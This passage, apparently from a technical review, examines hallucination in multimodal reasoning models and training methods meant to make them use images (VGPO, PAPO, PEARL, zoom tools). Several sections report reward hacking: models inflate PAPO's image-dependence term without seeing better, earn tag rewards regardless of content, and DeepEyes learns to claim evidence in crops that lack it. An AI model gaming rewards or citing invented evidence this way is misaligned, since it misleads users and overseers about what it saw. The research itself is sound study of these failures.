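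The tests covered Ovis2.5, with 2 billion parameters, and Qwen3-VL, with 32 billion. The table gives the results for linear probes trained on the matched pairs, where chance accuracy is 50%. The residual stream is the hidden state that each layer updates and passes on.

| Model | Benchmark | Probe on residual stream | Probe on best attention output | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5 | VQA-RAD | 75.0% | 74.7% | 61.9% |
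| Ovis2.5 | MMMU-Pro | 65.0% | 68.0% | 57.7% |
| Ovis2.5 | MedXpertQA | 68.0% | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | VQA-RAD | 72.0% | 81.0% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | MMMU-Pro | 57.8% | 63.7% | 54.8% |
| Qwen3-VL | MedXpertQA | 57.2% | 69.3% | 45.5% |

The evidence is strongest on VQA-RAD, where the residual-stream probes beat the text classifier by about 13 points in both models. Elsewhere the advantage is sometimes very small, as with Ovis2.5 on MedXpertQA, where it is 1.3 points and the training set had only nine matched pairs. On the same benchmark, a probe on another part of Ovis2.5 scored 63.3%, below the text classifier's 66.7%, although the paper states that the linear probes always beat the classifier.

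The accuracies in the attention column are probably too high, because Ben-Levi and colleagues tried every attention head and layer and reported the best test accuracy. If a thousand probes each guessed at random on 100 examples, the best would score about 66%. Averaging over repeated test sets reduces this effect, but selection could not have raised the text classifier's accuracy to a comparable degree.

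Another set of probes used the difference between the activations with and without the image. On the residual stream, these scored between 71% and 97% on the same benchmarks. The scores are less impressive because the label itself comes from comparing the responses with and without the image. Much of the difference in activations would reflect whether the model gave similar answers in both cases, or gave an ordinary answer in one and said the image was missing in the other.

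The researchers found no usable signal in the vision encoder. For the matched pairs, this follows from the design, since both responses in a pair are to the same image and the encoder doesn't receive the question.

Accuracy was higher on VQA-RAD than on the other benchmarks, and Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages come in two kinds. In a "textual bias" mirage, the model answers from the wording and ignores vision altogether. In a "spurious image" mirage, it builds a false visual representation and answers from that. To see how much the wording helps a model, they defined a Prior Harnessing Index:

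PHI = log *p*(correct answer | question) − log *p*(correct answer | "What is the answer?")

For Ovis2.5, this averaged 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. The text of a VQA-RAD question therefore tended to make the correct answer less likely, which fits the idea that mirages on this benchmark have another source. This result doesn't show that the model formed a false image. Ben-Levi and colleagues present the two kinds as a hypothesis and describe their central claim as correlational.

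They also suggest that reinforcement learning produces both kinds, because either can lead to a rewarded answer. They did not probe a model before and after reinforcement learning, so this remains untested.

### Training models to look later in the chain

Testing whether lost attention causes errors requires an intervention. Wang, Xiong and colleagues changed the training, Ma and colleagues changed word probabilities during generation, and Sun and colleagues changed when the model had access to the image. Liu and colleagues also intervened by steering the model, but they targeted the length of the reasoning rather than attention.

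Wang, Xiong and colleagues' method, Visually-Guided Policy Optimization (VGPO), keeps the outcome reward but changes how training distributes it over tokens. It first averages the hidden states of all the image tokens into one vector. Each token the model writes then gets a visual focus score between 0 and 1, based on how closely its own hidden state points in the same direction. In the second half of the response, VGPO boosts the top-scoring fifth of tokens by an amount that grows to 30% at the end. Finally, it adjusts the usual advantage *A*:

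*A*′ = *A* × (1 + ψ) × (1 + φ)

Here ψ is positive for tokens with more visual focus than the response's average, and φ is positive for responses with more total focus than the group's average. In the triangle example, a right answer had an advantage of 1.22. If φ = 0.2 for that response, a token with ψ = 0.4 in the sentence about the diagram would get an advantage of 2.05, and a token with ψ = −0.3 in the subtraction would get 1.02.

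But the focus score doesn't measure whether the model has read the image correctly. Answer 2, which described the wrong triangle and still reached 70°, would get the same boost if its tokens were equally close to the image vector. The total in φ is also a sum over tokens, not an average, so it favors long responses. A 500-token response with an average score of 0.6 totals 300, while a more focused 300-token response averaging 0.7 totals only 210.

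The main comparison used Qwen2.5-VL-7B. DAPO is a variant of GRPO, and VGPO uses DAPO's clipping settings. The entropy version adjusts advantages using the model's uncertainty about its next token and does not measure visual focus.

| Training | Mathematics benchmarks | Image-dependent benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 50.0% | 48.7% |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% |
| DAPO | 63.8% | 59.6% |
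| DAPO with entropy weighting | 65.6% | 61.9% |
| VGPO | 66.6% | 63.3% |
| VGPO with the boost applied to the whole response | 53.0% | 54.2% |

VGPO did better than DAPO, but entropy weighting achieved more than 60% of that gain. A good part of the benefit may therefore come from weighting tokens unequally, whatever the basis for the weights. Most of VGPO's improvement on the image-dependent benchmarks came from counting, where it scored 95.5% compared with DAPO's 85.5%. When the researchers trained on Geometry3K instead of their main dataset, VGPO scored lower than DAPO at counting (80.5% compared with 85.5%), although its overall averages were still higher.

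The last row shows that encouraging visual focus does not always help. Boosting visual tokens throughout the response, rather than only in its second half, made the model much worse than ordinary DAPO. Wang, Xiong and colleagues argue that the model already attends to the image early on, and that pushing it further draws attention away from the question.

After VGPO training, the model paid more attention to the image throughout its responses, and that attention declined less as they went on. The comparison was with the model before VGPO, so it doesn't separate the effect of visual weighting from that of ordinary reinforcement learning. The benchmarks also measured correct answers, not invented details. The experiment therefore shows that this training can improve accuracy, but not whether fading attention had been causing hallucinations. The researchers acknowledge that some final steps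 need only logic or arithmetic, which leaves little reason to require visual focus in those steps.

### Divergent thinking and visual entropy

Ma and colleagues trace hallucination to "divergent thinking", the associative steps in which they found about five times as much hallucination as in others. To detect such steps automatically, they used the image tokens' final hidden states to calculate how strongly each one predicts each word. The "visual entropy" of a word *y* measures how widely this support is spread over the *m* image tokens:

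*E*(*y*) = −Σ *p*ᵢ(*y*) log *p*ᵢ(*y*) / log *m*

With 1,024 image tokens, a word has an entropy of 0 if all its support comes from one token, 0.5 if it comes equally from 32 tokens, and 1 if it comes equally from all of them. These values assume that the probabilities are normalized to add up to one across the image. The published formula omits this step, but a scale from 0 to 1 requires it.

Divergent segments had higher visual entropy, and a simple statistical model could predict the labels from it very well. But a word such as "sky" may also have high entropy because half the picture supports it, even though the sky is clearly visible. The score depends only on the word and the image, so a word has the same entropy wherever it appears in the chain. Dilution therefore doesn't affect the score, but the score also can't show whether the model was attending to the image when it wrote the word.

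The intervention applies when a word's entropy exceeds 0.5. It multiplies the probability of each candidate word by *e*^(−0.75*E*), where *E* is the candidate's entropy. This cuts a word with maximum entropy to 47% of its original weight and leaves a word with zero entropy unchanged. The model then chooses from the adjusted probabilities. The share of descriptions with invented objects fell by about a third in each of the three models Ma and colleagues tested. In R1-OneVision, it fell from 23.2% to 15.8%.

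The method also seemed to improve reasoning, but the headline figures for PixelReasoner mix results from two ways of choosing words. When the model always chose the most probable word, invented objects fell from 22.0% to 15.4% and the MathVista score rose by 0.5 points. With random sampling, invented objects fell from 25.8% to 21.5% and the MathVista score rose by 1.4 points. The headline figures match the first set of results for invented objects and the second for MathVista.

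Ma and colleagues also replaced their penalty with PAI, an existing method that increases attention to the image, during the same divergent steps. Invented objects fell from 22.0% to 19.6%. This is the closest of these experiments to a direct test of attention, and it suggests that low attention causes some hallucination. The word penalty worked better, but there is no way to tell whether the two interventions were equally strong, so the comparison doesn't show that attention is the lesser cause. The penalty's success also doesn't prove that associative thinking is the cause, because discouraging words with diffuse visual support could reduce invented objects whatever led the model to them.

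### Feeding the image in again

Sun and colleagues tested how much models depend on the image late in their reasoning. They stopped the reasoning midway, removed the image and had the model continue from its own text. Accuracy on a hard subset of MathVista fell by only about 2 points. They conclude that the text written so far dominates the rest of the reasoning.

This experiment measures dependence on the image more directly than an attention share does, because it removes the image itself. But a small drop in accuracy does not necessarily mean that the model neglected the image. The model may already have written down everything it needed from the image, or the question may have been answerable from its wording alone. Removing the image before the reasoning starts would help distinguish these cases, because accuracy would then fall much more in the first case.

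Take-along Visual Conditioning supplies the image again at critical stages of the reasoning and removes redundant image tokens to limit the added computation. This partly reverses the dilution of attention to the image. With 1,000 image tokens, 2,000 text tokens and evenly spread attention, the image's share is 33%. A second copy compressed to 250 tokens raises it to 38%, and a full second copy raises it to 50%. The new copy may also be more useful than the first. In many models the image comes before the question, and a token can draw only on tokens that precede it, so only the later copy's representation can reflect what the user asked.

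Sun and colleagues report that their method achieved an average gain of 3.4% over the previous best method on five mathematical benchmarks. They applied it to Qwen2-VL and used long reasoning chains collected by distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of showing the model the image again, because better training examples could also have raised the score. They found that showing the image again was not enough on highly complex problems, where the model also needed to reason better.

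Processing the image repeatedly takes more computation and memory, and *Remember-R1* (2026) warns that it may break up the reasoning. The paper proposes using reinforcement learning to supervise how the model uses visual evidence along its original chain of thought, without feeding the image in again.

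## Training methods that reward looking at the image

If an outcome reward causes reasoning hallucination, changing the reward should make misread labels and invented objects rarer, while errors in logic and arithmetic stay about as common. If both kinds of error fall equally, the new method may just train the model better overall. Even if only perception errors fall, the evidence is indirect, because extra practice in reading diagrams would also help a model whose reading the outcome reward had not harmed. A fair test therefore needs a baseline tuned with equal care, and benchmarks that measure perception as well as mathematics.

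### Comparing an intact image with a masked one

Perception-Aware Policy Optimization (PAPO) is the method that Wang and colleagues designed after attributing 67% of a GRPO-trained model's errors to perception. It keeps the outcome reward and adds a term to the GRPO objective. The model writes its answers with the intact image, as usual. It then computes the probabilities of the same tokens again with about 60% of the image blacked out in small squares chosen at random. For each token, the ratio of the two probabilities is

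*r* = *p*(token | question, image) / *p*(token | question, masked image)

and the token's score is

*s* = *r* − log *r* − 1

The score is zero when masking makes no difference and grows as the two probabilities differ more. It estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions with and without most of the image. GRPO's own divergence term is a penalty, but PAPO adds this one to the objective, multiplied by a small coefficient γ, so training increases the difference between the two sets of predictions.

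In the triangle example, suppose the model gives the label "50" a probability of 0.9 with the intact diagram and 0.3 with the masked one. The ratio is 3 and the score is 3 − 1.10 − 1 = 0.90. The "70" at the end of the subtraction follows from the text already written, so its probability might be 0.99 in both cases, and its score would be zero. With γ = 0.02, the label adds 0.018 to the objective, which is small compared with an advantage of 1.22.

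The printed formula inverts the ratio GRPO uses for its own penalty. With GRPO's usual version, the label's score would be 0.43. Both versions favor tokens that depend on the image, but the printed one grows much faster when the ratio is large.

Neither version checks whether the model has read the image correctly. A wrong label gets the same score as a right one if it depends on the image as strongly, so only the outcome reward encourages correctness.

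### What PAPO improved

Wang and colleagues trained each pair of models on the same set of about 38,800 questions with the same rewards. They sorted their benchmarks by how much of the information needed to answer is in the question text. The image-dependent group contains logic puzzles, counting, MMMU-Pro and the image-heavy part of MathVerse.

| Model and baseline method | Other benchmarks, baseline → PAPO | Image-dependent benchmarks, baseline → PAPO |
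|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, GRPO | 51.9% → 53.4% | 43.0% → 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GRPO | 62.5% → 63.5% | 54.1% → 59.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, GRPO | 49.1% → 51.4% | 44.0% → 46.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, DAPO | 55.0% → 57.1% | 49.1% → 52.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, DAPO | 57.6% → 65.8% | 51.8% → 59.8% |

In four of the five comparisons, the gain is larger on the image-dependent benchmarks, as expected if the method improves the use of images. Wang and colleagues report the gains as percentages of the baseline score: 4.4% to 17.5% overall and 8.0% to 19.1% on image-dependent tasks. The second range covers only the 7-billion-parameter models; the smaller models gained 5.6% to 6.3% on these tasks.

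The last row is the exception, and the largest figures come from it. The DAPO baseline for the 7-billion-parameter model collapsed late in training, so PAPO was being compared with a failed run. When Wang and colleagues stabilized that baseline with an extra term, its overall average rose from 55.0% to 62.3%, compared with 63.2% for PAPO. Nearly nine-tenths of PAPO's apparent gain had come from avoiding most of the damage caused by the collapse.

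PAPO's lead over GRPO also shrinks when the GRPO baseline is better. With the reference penalty removed from both methods, GRPO averaged 61.3% and PAPO 61.5% at 7 billion parameters. PAPO was 1.2 points better on the image-dependent benchmarks and 0.7 points worse on the others, which fits the selective pattern, though the effect is small. At 3 billion parameters, PAPO kept a clearer lead of 3 points.

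Much of PAPO's gain on image-dependent benchmarks comes from counting. With the 7-billion-parameter model and ordinary GRPO, PAPO raised the counting score from 73.9% to 89.8%, which accounts for three-quarters of the improvement on these benchmarks. The other three rose by an average of 1.7 points.

Wang and colleagues also tested the models on OCRBench v2, which depends more on perception than on mathematics and includes a good deal of reading text in images. GRPO alone raised the 3-billion-parameter model from 20.1% to 26.3%, and PAPO raised it to 27.2%. The larger model went from 27.8% to 31.2% with GRPO and 32.1% with PAPO. Most of the improvement therefore came from training with an outcome reward, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such a reward teaches models to stop looking at the image. PAPO's additional gain of 0.9 points at both sizes is in the predicted direction.

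### Whether perception errors fell

Wang and colleagues report that PAPO reduced perception errors by 30.5%. If perception errors made up 67% of all errors and nothing else changed, this reduction would remove about 20% of wrong answers. But on the four benchmarks they sampled from, the 3-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose only from 44.8% to 46.0%, which means about 2% fewer wrong answers.

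One possible explanation is that the model still got many questions wrong, but for a different reason. A model that now reads a label correctly may still choose the wrong theorem. The 30.5% figure may also apply only to the sampled questions. Wang and colleagues followed up on 60 questions where the GRPO model had made perception errors. PAPO answered 41% of them correctly, made another perception error on 24%, and made a different kind of error on 25%. These figures don't account for the other 10%.

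The follow-up has no control. It covers only questions that the GRPO model got wrong, and any second model, or even a second run of the same one, would get some of them right. It also leaves out new perception errors on questions that the GRPO model got right. Running the GRPO model again on the same 60 questions would show how many of the corrections were due to PAPO.

### How a model can exploit the added term

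The same weights produce both probabilities in PAPO's ratio, so training can raise the ratio without improving how well the model reads the image. If the probability of "50" stays at 0.9 with the intact diagram but drops from 0.3 to 0.01 with the masked one, the ratio rises from 3 to 90. The score from the printed formula then rises from 0.9 to 84.5. Even when multiplied by 0.02, the new score is larger than the advantage for a right answer.

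In the experiments, over-optimizing the term made training collapse. A collapsed 7-billion-parameter model often began with a relevant sentence, then wrote unrelated words and numbers. GPT-4.1-mini rated the collapsed model's responses about 18% lower for relevance than the GRPO model's. The difference between the collapsed model's predictions with and without the mask also varied 8.4 times as much from token to token.

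Larger models collapsed more easily, as did models trained with a higher γ or a completely black image. At γ = 0.04, the 3-billion-parameter model's average score fell to 34.4%, compared with 47.9% for plain GRPO.

Before a collapse, the model's predictions became less certain with both the intact and the masked image. Wang and colleagues therefore added two penalties on this uncertainty, measured as entropy. The full objective is

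GRPO objective + γ × divergence − η₁ × entropy with the image − η₂ × entropy with the masked image

Penalizing the entropy with both the intact and the masked image prevented the collapse at γ = 0.02, and the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 61.7%. Penalizing only the entropy with the intact image also prevented it, with an average of 61.1%, while penalizing only the entropy with the masked image delayed it. Dependence on the image is thus a proxy that a model can increase without perceiving the image more accurately, much as it can earn an outcome reward with a lucky guess.

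### A checklist of visual questions

Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning (PEARL) directly checks how well the model reads the image. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 turn each training problem into a checklist of simple questions with short, verifiable answers, such as a count or a label. For the triangle, the questions might ask for the two marked angles. Some answers are shown directly in the image, while others require a one-step calculation or working backwards from the problem's known answer. The checklist is therefore not purely visual, and it can contain GPT-4.1's mistakes.

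During training, the model first answers the checklist five times without reasoning. Each attempt earns the share of its answers that are correct, and the average over the five attempts, *R̄*, has two uses. If *R̄* is zero, PEARL skips the main problem. Otherwise, the model solves the problem in the usual way, and PEARL multiplies the advantage of every answer by a weight:

*A*′ = *A* × min(*R̄*, 0.5)

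A separate GRPO objective, with a coefficient of 0.1, rewards correct checklist answers directly.

Suppose the model gets two of its ten checklist answers about the triangle correct, so *R̄* = 0.2. A correct final answer then has an advantage of 0.24 instead of 1.22. If at least half the checklist answers are correct, the advantage is 0.61. The gate is lenient, since one correct answer in ten is enough to pass.

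PEARL applies the weight to the whole group of answers because it doesn't compare the checklist with each chain of thought. The correct reading in answer 1 and the lucky misreading in answer 2 still receive equal advantages. PEARL only reduces the effect of lucky misreadings on images that the model reads badly.

### What PEARL improved

Zhang and colleagues used WeMath to compare errors before and after training. Plain GRPO substantially reduced reasoning errors but left perception errors almost unchanged, while PEARL reduced both. This suggests that the outcome reward did little to improve perception but did not damage it. Wang and colleagues had earlier classified errors only in a trained model, so their results could not show how training had changed them.

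On six benchmarks of mathematics and logic, including a version of MathVerse with the question inside the image, PEARL had the highest average:

| Model | Base | GRPO | DAPO | PAPO with GRPO | PAPO with DAPO | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 31.8 | 34.8 | 36.6 | 36.0 | 39.2 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 40.1 | 44.2 | 45.1 | 45.8 | 44.4 | 47.9 |

The table is also an outside check on PAPO, which beat its baseline in three of four comparisons and lost the fourth by 0.7 points. For PEARL, DAPO is a fairer baseline than GRPO because both PEARL and DAPO filter out uninformative questions and drop the reference penalty. In the larger model, PEARL beat GRPO by 3.7 points, of which 0.9 came from adding those two changes to a version that already had the checklist. PEARL's abstract reports a 6.6-point advantage over GRPO on MathVerse, but the results table shows 4.4 for the larger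 model and 5.6 for the smaller.

The direct reward for checklist answers seems to matter most. When its coefficient was set to zero, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 44.8, no better than DAPO, although the gate and the weight were apparently still in place. This makes it less likely that PEARL works mainly by withholding credit from correct answers reached after misreading the image. A more detailed checklist based on a full description of each image scored 45.5, worse than one based on the problem itself.

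Zhang and colleagues also trained models only on the checklists. With checklists for Geometry3K, the 7-billion-parameter model improved from 40.1 to 42.4, compared with 43.0 after ordinary training on the problems. The smaller model improved by only 1.0 point, compared with 3.5 after ordinary training. Simple visual questions can therefore produce much of the gain in the larger model. But Zhang, Peng and colleagues got 86% of the normal gain in a model of that size by training it on blank images, so better perception isn't the only explanation. Training on the checklists with blank images would show how much of the gain depends on seeing the images.

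PEARL also raised the average score on a set of general and perception benchmarks from 62.1 to 68.0, but this comparison is only with the untrained model. Some of the gain could come from ordinary reinforcement learning, since GRPO alone improved text reading in the PAPO study.

PEARL's advantage over GRPO was smaller in a 32-billion-parameter model, at 1.4 points. In Qwen3-VL-8B, GRPO lowered the average from 62.0 to 61.1 and PEARL raised it to 63.5. Zhang and colleagues limited responses to 2,048 tokens, which is shorter than the model's normal reasoning, so neither result shows what full training would do.

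### Rewards for boxes, points and text

Some tasks allow a program to score perception without a checklist. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-R1*, trained small Qwen models with GRPO and a different reward for each task:

- For finding a described object, the reward is the overlap between the model's box and the correct one.
- For counting, the model marks a point on each object, and the reward depends on the distance to the true positions.
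- For reading a page, the reward depends on how many edits would turn the model's text into the correct text.

When a picture contains several objects, the program first pairs the model's points or boxes with the true ones in the way that gives the highest total reward, so the model doesn't lose credit for listing the objects in a different order.

Reinforcement learning can improve perception when the reward measures it. After this kind of training, the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL gained 17.9 points on a counting benchmark and 4.2 points on an object-location benchmark. Its error rate on English pages, measured in edits, fell from 8.0% to 3.5%. Yu and colleagues trained separately for each task and tested on the same kind of task, so the results don't show that the improvement would carry over to long solutions of geometry problems.

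They also found that models did better on these tasks when they didn't write out their reasoning. This fits Liu and colleagues' result that reasoning models scored lower on simple visual questions, since locating an object takes only one step.

*Dr. Seg* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to reason about which object a question refers to and then mark that object. It rewards the model for enclosing part of its reasoning in "look" tags, which are meant to show the visual details it is considering. The reward doesn't depend on what is between the tags, so a model could earn it by describing a detail that isn't in the image. Adding the tags raised the score on the main benchmark from 65.5 to 66.1. Sun and colleagues attribute this gain to a wider search for visual cues, and they did not intend the tags as a check on what the model saw.

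The accuracy reward checks the boxes and points by combining box overlap, the number of objects and the distance between points. A measure that varies widely can dominate the others, and when Sun and colleagues added up the raw values, the score fell to 64.7. They therefore replaced each value with its rank among recent results, so that an overlap better than 80% of recent ones earns 0.8. With both changes, the method gained 4.5 points on counting and 2.4 on detecting objects over a close baseline. These perception results measure where the model points, not whether its written reasoning is true.

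### One answer after two chains

In reasoning-conditioned preference optimization, Kong and colleagues compare the same answer after a sound chain of thought and after a damaged one. They also compare whole responses, as Fang and colleagues do in their preference training.

Each pair contains a good reasoning chain and a bad one. The model first learns a step-by-step format from 10,000 examples. To produce the good chain, a tree search then explores solutions, with up to three next steps at each point. Qwen3-VL scores each finished solution for agreement with the image, sound logic and a correct answer, and these scores guide the search towards promising steps. After at most 30 rounds, the best solution supplies both the good chain and the preferred answer. The bad chain is an ordinary one with its most image-focused words deleted.

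For a good chain *c*⁺, a bad chain *c*⁻ and the preferred answer *a*, the added term minimizes

−log σ( β [ log( *p*(*a* | *c*⁺) / *p*_ref(*a* | *c*⁺) ) − log( *p*(*a* | *c*⁻) / *p*_ref(*a* | *c*⁻) ) ] )

All the probabilities also depend on the image and the question. Suppose the reference model gives the answer a probability of 0.6 after each chain. If training changes the two probabilities to 0.8 and 0.4, the expression in square brackets rises from 0 to log 2, or about 0.69, and the loss falls.

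This term makes the answer depend more on a sound chain, while the comparison between whole responses directly teaches the model to write one. Deleting words leaves broken sentences, so the model might learn to discount ungrammatical text more than false descriptions. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that adding other kinds of bad chain, such as ones with subtle logical faults, would make the training more complete.

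The method lowered the share of captions with invented objects in all four reasoning models, including the two whose results were given earlier. In the other two, the share fell from 30.7% to 18.7% (ThinkLite-VL) and from 31.7% to 24.3% (OpenVLThinker). On MMHal-Bench, GPT-4 found hallucinations in 41–55% of responses, down from 54–69%. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions about objects rose from 76.8% to 87.3% in R1-OneVision, but by less than 3 points in most of the other tests.

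The models also mentioned fewer of the objects that were in the pictures. On AMBER, R1-OneVision's coverage of real objects fell from 63.7% to 59.5%, while the share of responses with hallucinations fell from 35.6% to 20.8%. Mentioning fewer objects explains part of the drop in hallucinations, but probably not most of it.

Of these methods, this one has the broadest tests of hallucination. In an ablation, removing the new term did more harm than removing the tree search or the damaged chains. That is better evidence for the term than the comparisons with other teams' methods. But all four models started from Qwen2.5-VL, and Kong and colleagues did no outcome-reward training themselves. They repaired finished models using 5,000 preference pairs and a stronger model's judgments. Their success shows that the fault can be corrected regardless of its cause.

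### Cropping and zooming

A model can also look at an image again while it reasons. Usually, the model writes the coordinates of a region, and a program crops and enlarges that region and adds it to the context as new image tokens. This can reveal details that were blurred in the first view. In Qwen2.5-VL, an object of 56 by 56 pixels occupies about four image tokens, but 64 when enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels.

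An outcome reward is given for a correct final answer whether or not the crop contributed to it, so *CodeV* (2025) also rewards the model for zooming in on the right place. In its evaluation, GPT-4o inspects each crop, and a correct answer counts as faithful if at least one crop contains the relevant object. A model that makes many crops has many chances to pass, and the measure doesn't show whether the model read what was in them.

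Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, tested models on V\*, a benchmark about small details in large photographs. They replaced the first crop that each model requested with either a crop that showed the target or a random crop that didn't. They then checked if the model's next sentences correctly stated whether the target was there. FaithTwI is their own model.

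| Model | Denied a target that was in the crop | Claimed a target that was not in the crop | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 1.6% | 98.8% | 50.0% |
| PixelReasoner | 2.3% | 56.9% | 70.8% |
| CodeV | 87.9% | 0.7% | 55.2% |
| FaithTwI | 8.7% | 2.2% | 94.5% |

DeepEyes described the target as visible in almost every crop, so its descriptions didn't indicate whether the target was there. CodeV nearly always described the target as not visible, even though its training had rewarded zooming in on the right region. In one published example, CodeV described the target as not visible when it was, then zoomed in again and answered correctly. These descriptions may therefore be a pattern that leads to another crop, but they are still false.

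DeepEyes, PixelReasoner and CodeV also gained little from their zoom tools. They used them on more than 94% of questions, but having them improved accuracy by at most 3.0 points and sometimes lowered it. The whole image stays in the context, so a model can answer correctly from that while citing a crop that shows something else as evidence.

### How empty tool use develops

Zhao and colleagues then repeated the training of DeepEyes and tested the model at intervals. The share of irrelevant crops in which it claimed to see the target rose from 51.7% to 100%. Its accuracy on V\* without the tool, when it answered from the whole image, also rose, from 71.9% to 83.3%, so its perception didn't get worse in general. This is unusually direct evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model invent evidence more often, because the test follows one model through its training and uses crops whose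 content the researchers controlled. However, it comes from a single replication and concerns one kind of claim.

Zhao and colleagues argue that the two trends have a common cause. As the model gets better at answering without zooming, fewer training questions require it to read the crop, so the outcome reward does less and less to reinforce reading it. The model then loses no reward when it writes a false sentence such as "the crop shows the sign".

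Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, reached a similar conclusion by separating two sources of improvement. At each of 21 points in training, they measured a model's accuracy with the crop tool and without it. The change in accuracy with the tool is the sum of two parts:

change with tool = change without tool + change in the gap between them

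The gap is the share of questions the model gets right only when the tool is available minus the share it gets right only when the tool is unavailable. This includes questions where the model never calls the tool but answers differently because the prompt describes it.

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly without the tool. Using the tool corrects 6 of the wrong answers and spoils 4 of the right ones, for a total of 72. After training, the model answers 80 correctly without the tool, and using it corrects 4 answers and spoils 1, for a total of 83. Ten points of the 11-point improvement come from the model answering better without the tool. The tool still corrects a fifth of the model's wrong answers, so the model is no better at using it to fix mistakes and is only misled by it less often.

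Ma and colleagues tested two models with a tool for cropping and zooming on six benchmarks of fine visual detail. Qwen3-VL-8B had earlier training with the tool, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B had none. Most of the improvement from training also appeared without the tool, and training mainly reduced the harm that the tool did. Ma and colleagues write that the models learned to "coexist safely with tools rather than master them". Both models belong to the same family, and the paper limits its conclusion to cropping and zooming.

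### Choosing questions that require a second look

For FaithTwI, Zhao and colleagues kept a reward for correct answers and changed the questions. They used a program to find small objects in detailed photographs and a vision-language model to write questions about them. They discarded any question that this model could answer without the image.

As training went on, they also tested the current model on each candidate question, both with the whole image alone and with the correct crop added. They kept the question only if the crop raised accuracy by a set amount. A question is useful if the model answers it correctly in two of eight attempts with the whole image and seven of eight with the crop. If the model is right seven times either way, the question no longer teaches it to read the crop. During training, the model has to find the region on its own.

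Another reward favors answering without the tool when the model can already do so reliably. The researchers also made some questions unanswerable by blurring or covering the target. They made similar edits to irrelevant parts of other images so that the model wouldn't treat any edit as a sign that a question is unanswerable. OpenAI's training with missing inputs likewise rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't answer.

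FaithTwI scored 90.1% on V\* and 77.3% on the 8K version of HR-Bench, another test of small details. Its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 78.5% and 67.9%. FaithTwI also beat CodeV, by 70.7% to 62.2% on HaloQuest, a hallucination benchmark, and by 57.1% to 54.9% on VizWiz. When Zhao and colleagues tested FaithTwI on its own crops instead of replacements, it reported an absent target as present in 18.2% of cases. The rate for random crops was 2.2%, perhaps because a crop that narrowly misses its target is more confusing than a random one.

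These results suggest that the problem is less the outcome reward itself than its combination with questions that don't require the image. Ye and colleagues came to a similar view after finding that a model trained on grey images learned nothing about plots it had to see. Rewarding correct answers can teach a model to look at the image if it can't answer correctly otherwise. However, FaithTwI's training also taught the model to say when a target is missing, which could lower the rate of false claims whatever the other questions were. Training one copy of the model on only the selected questions and another on only the unanswerable ones would separate the two effects.
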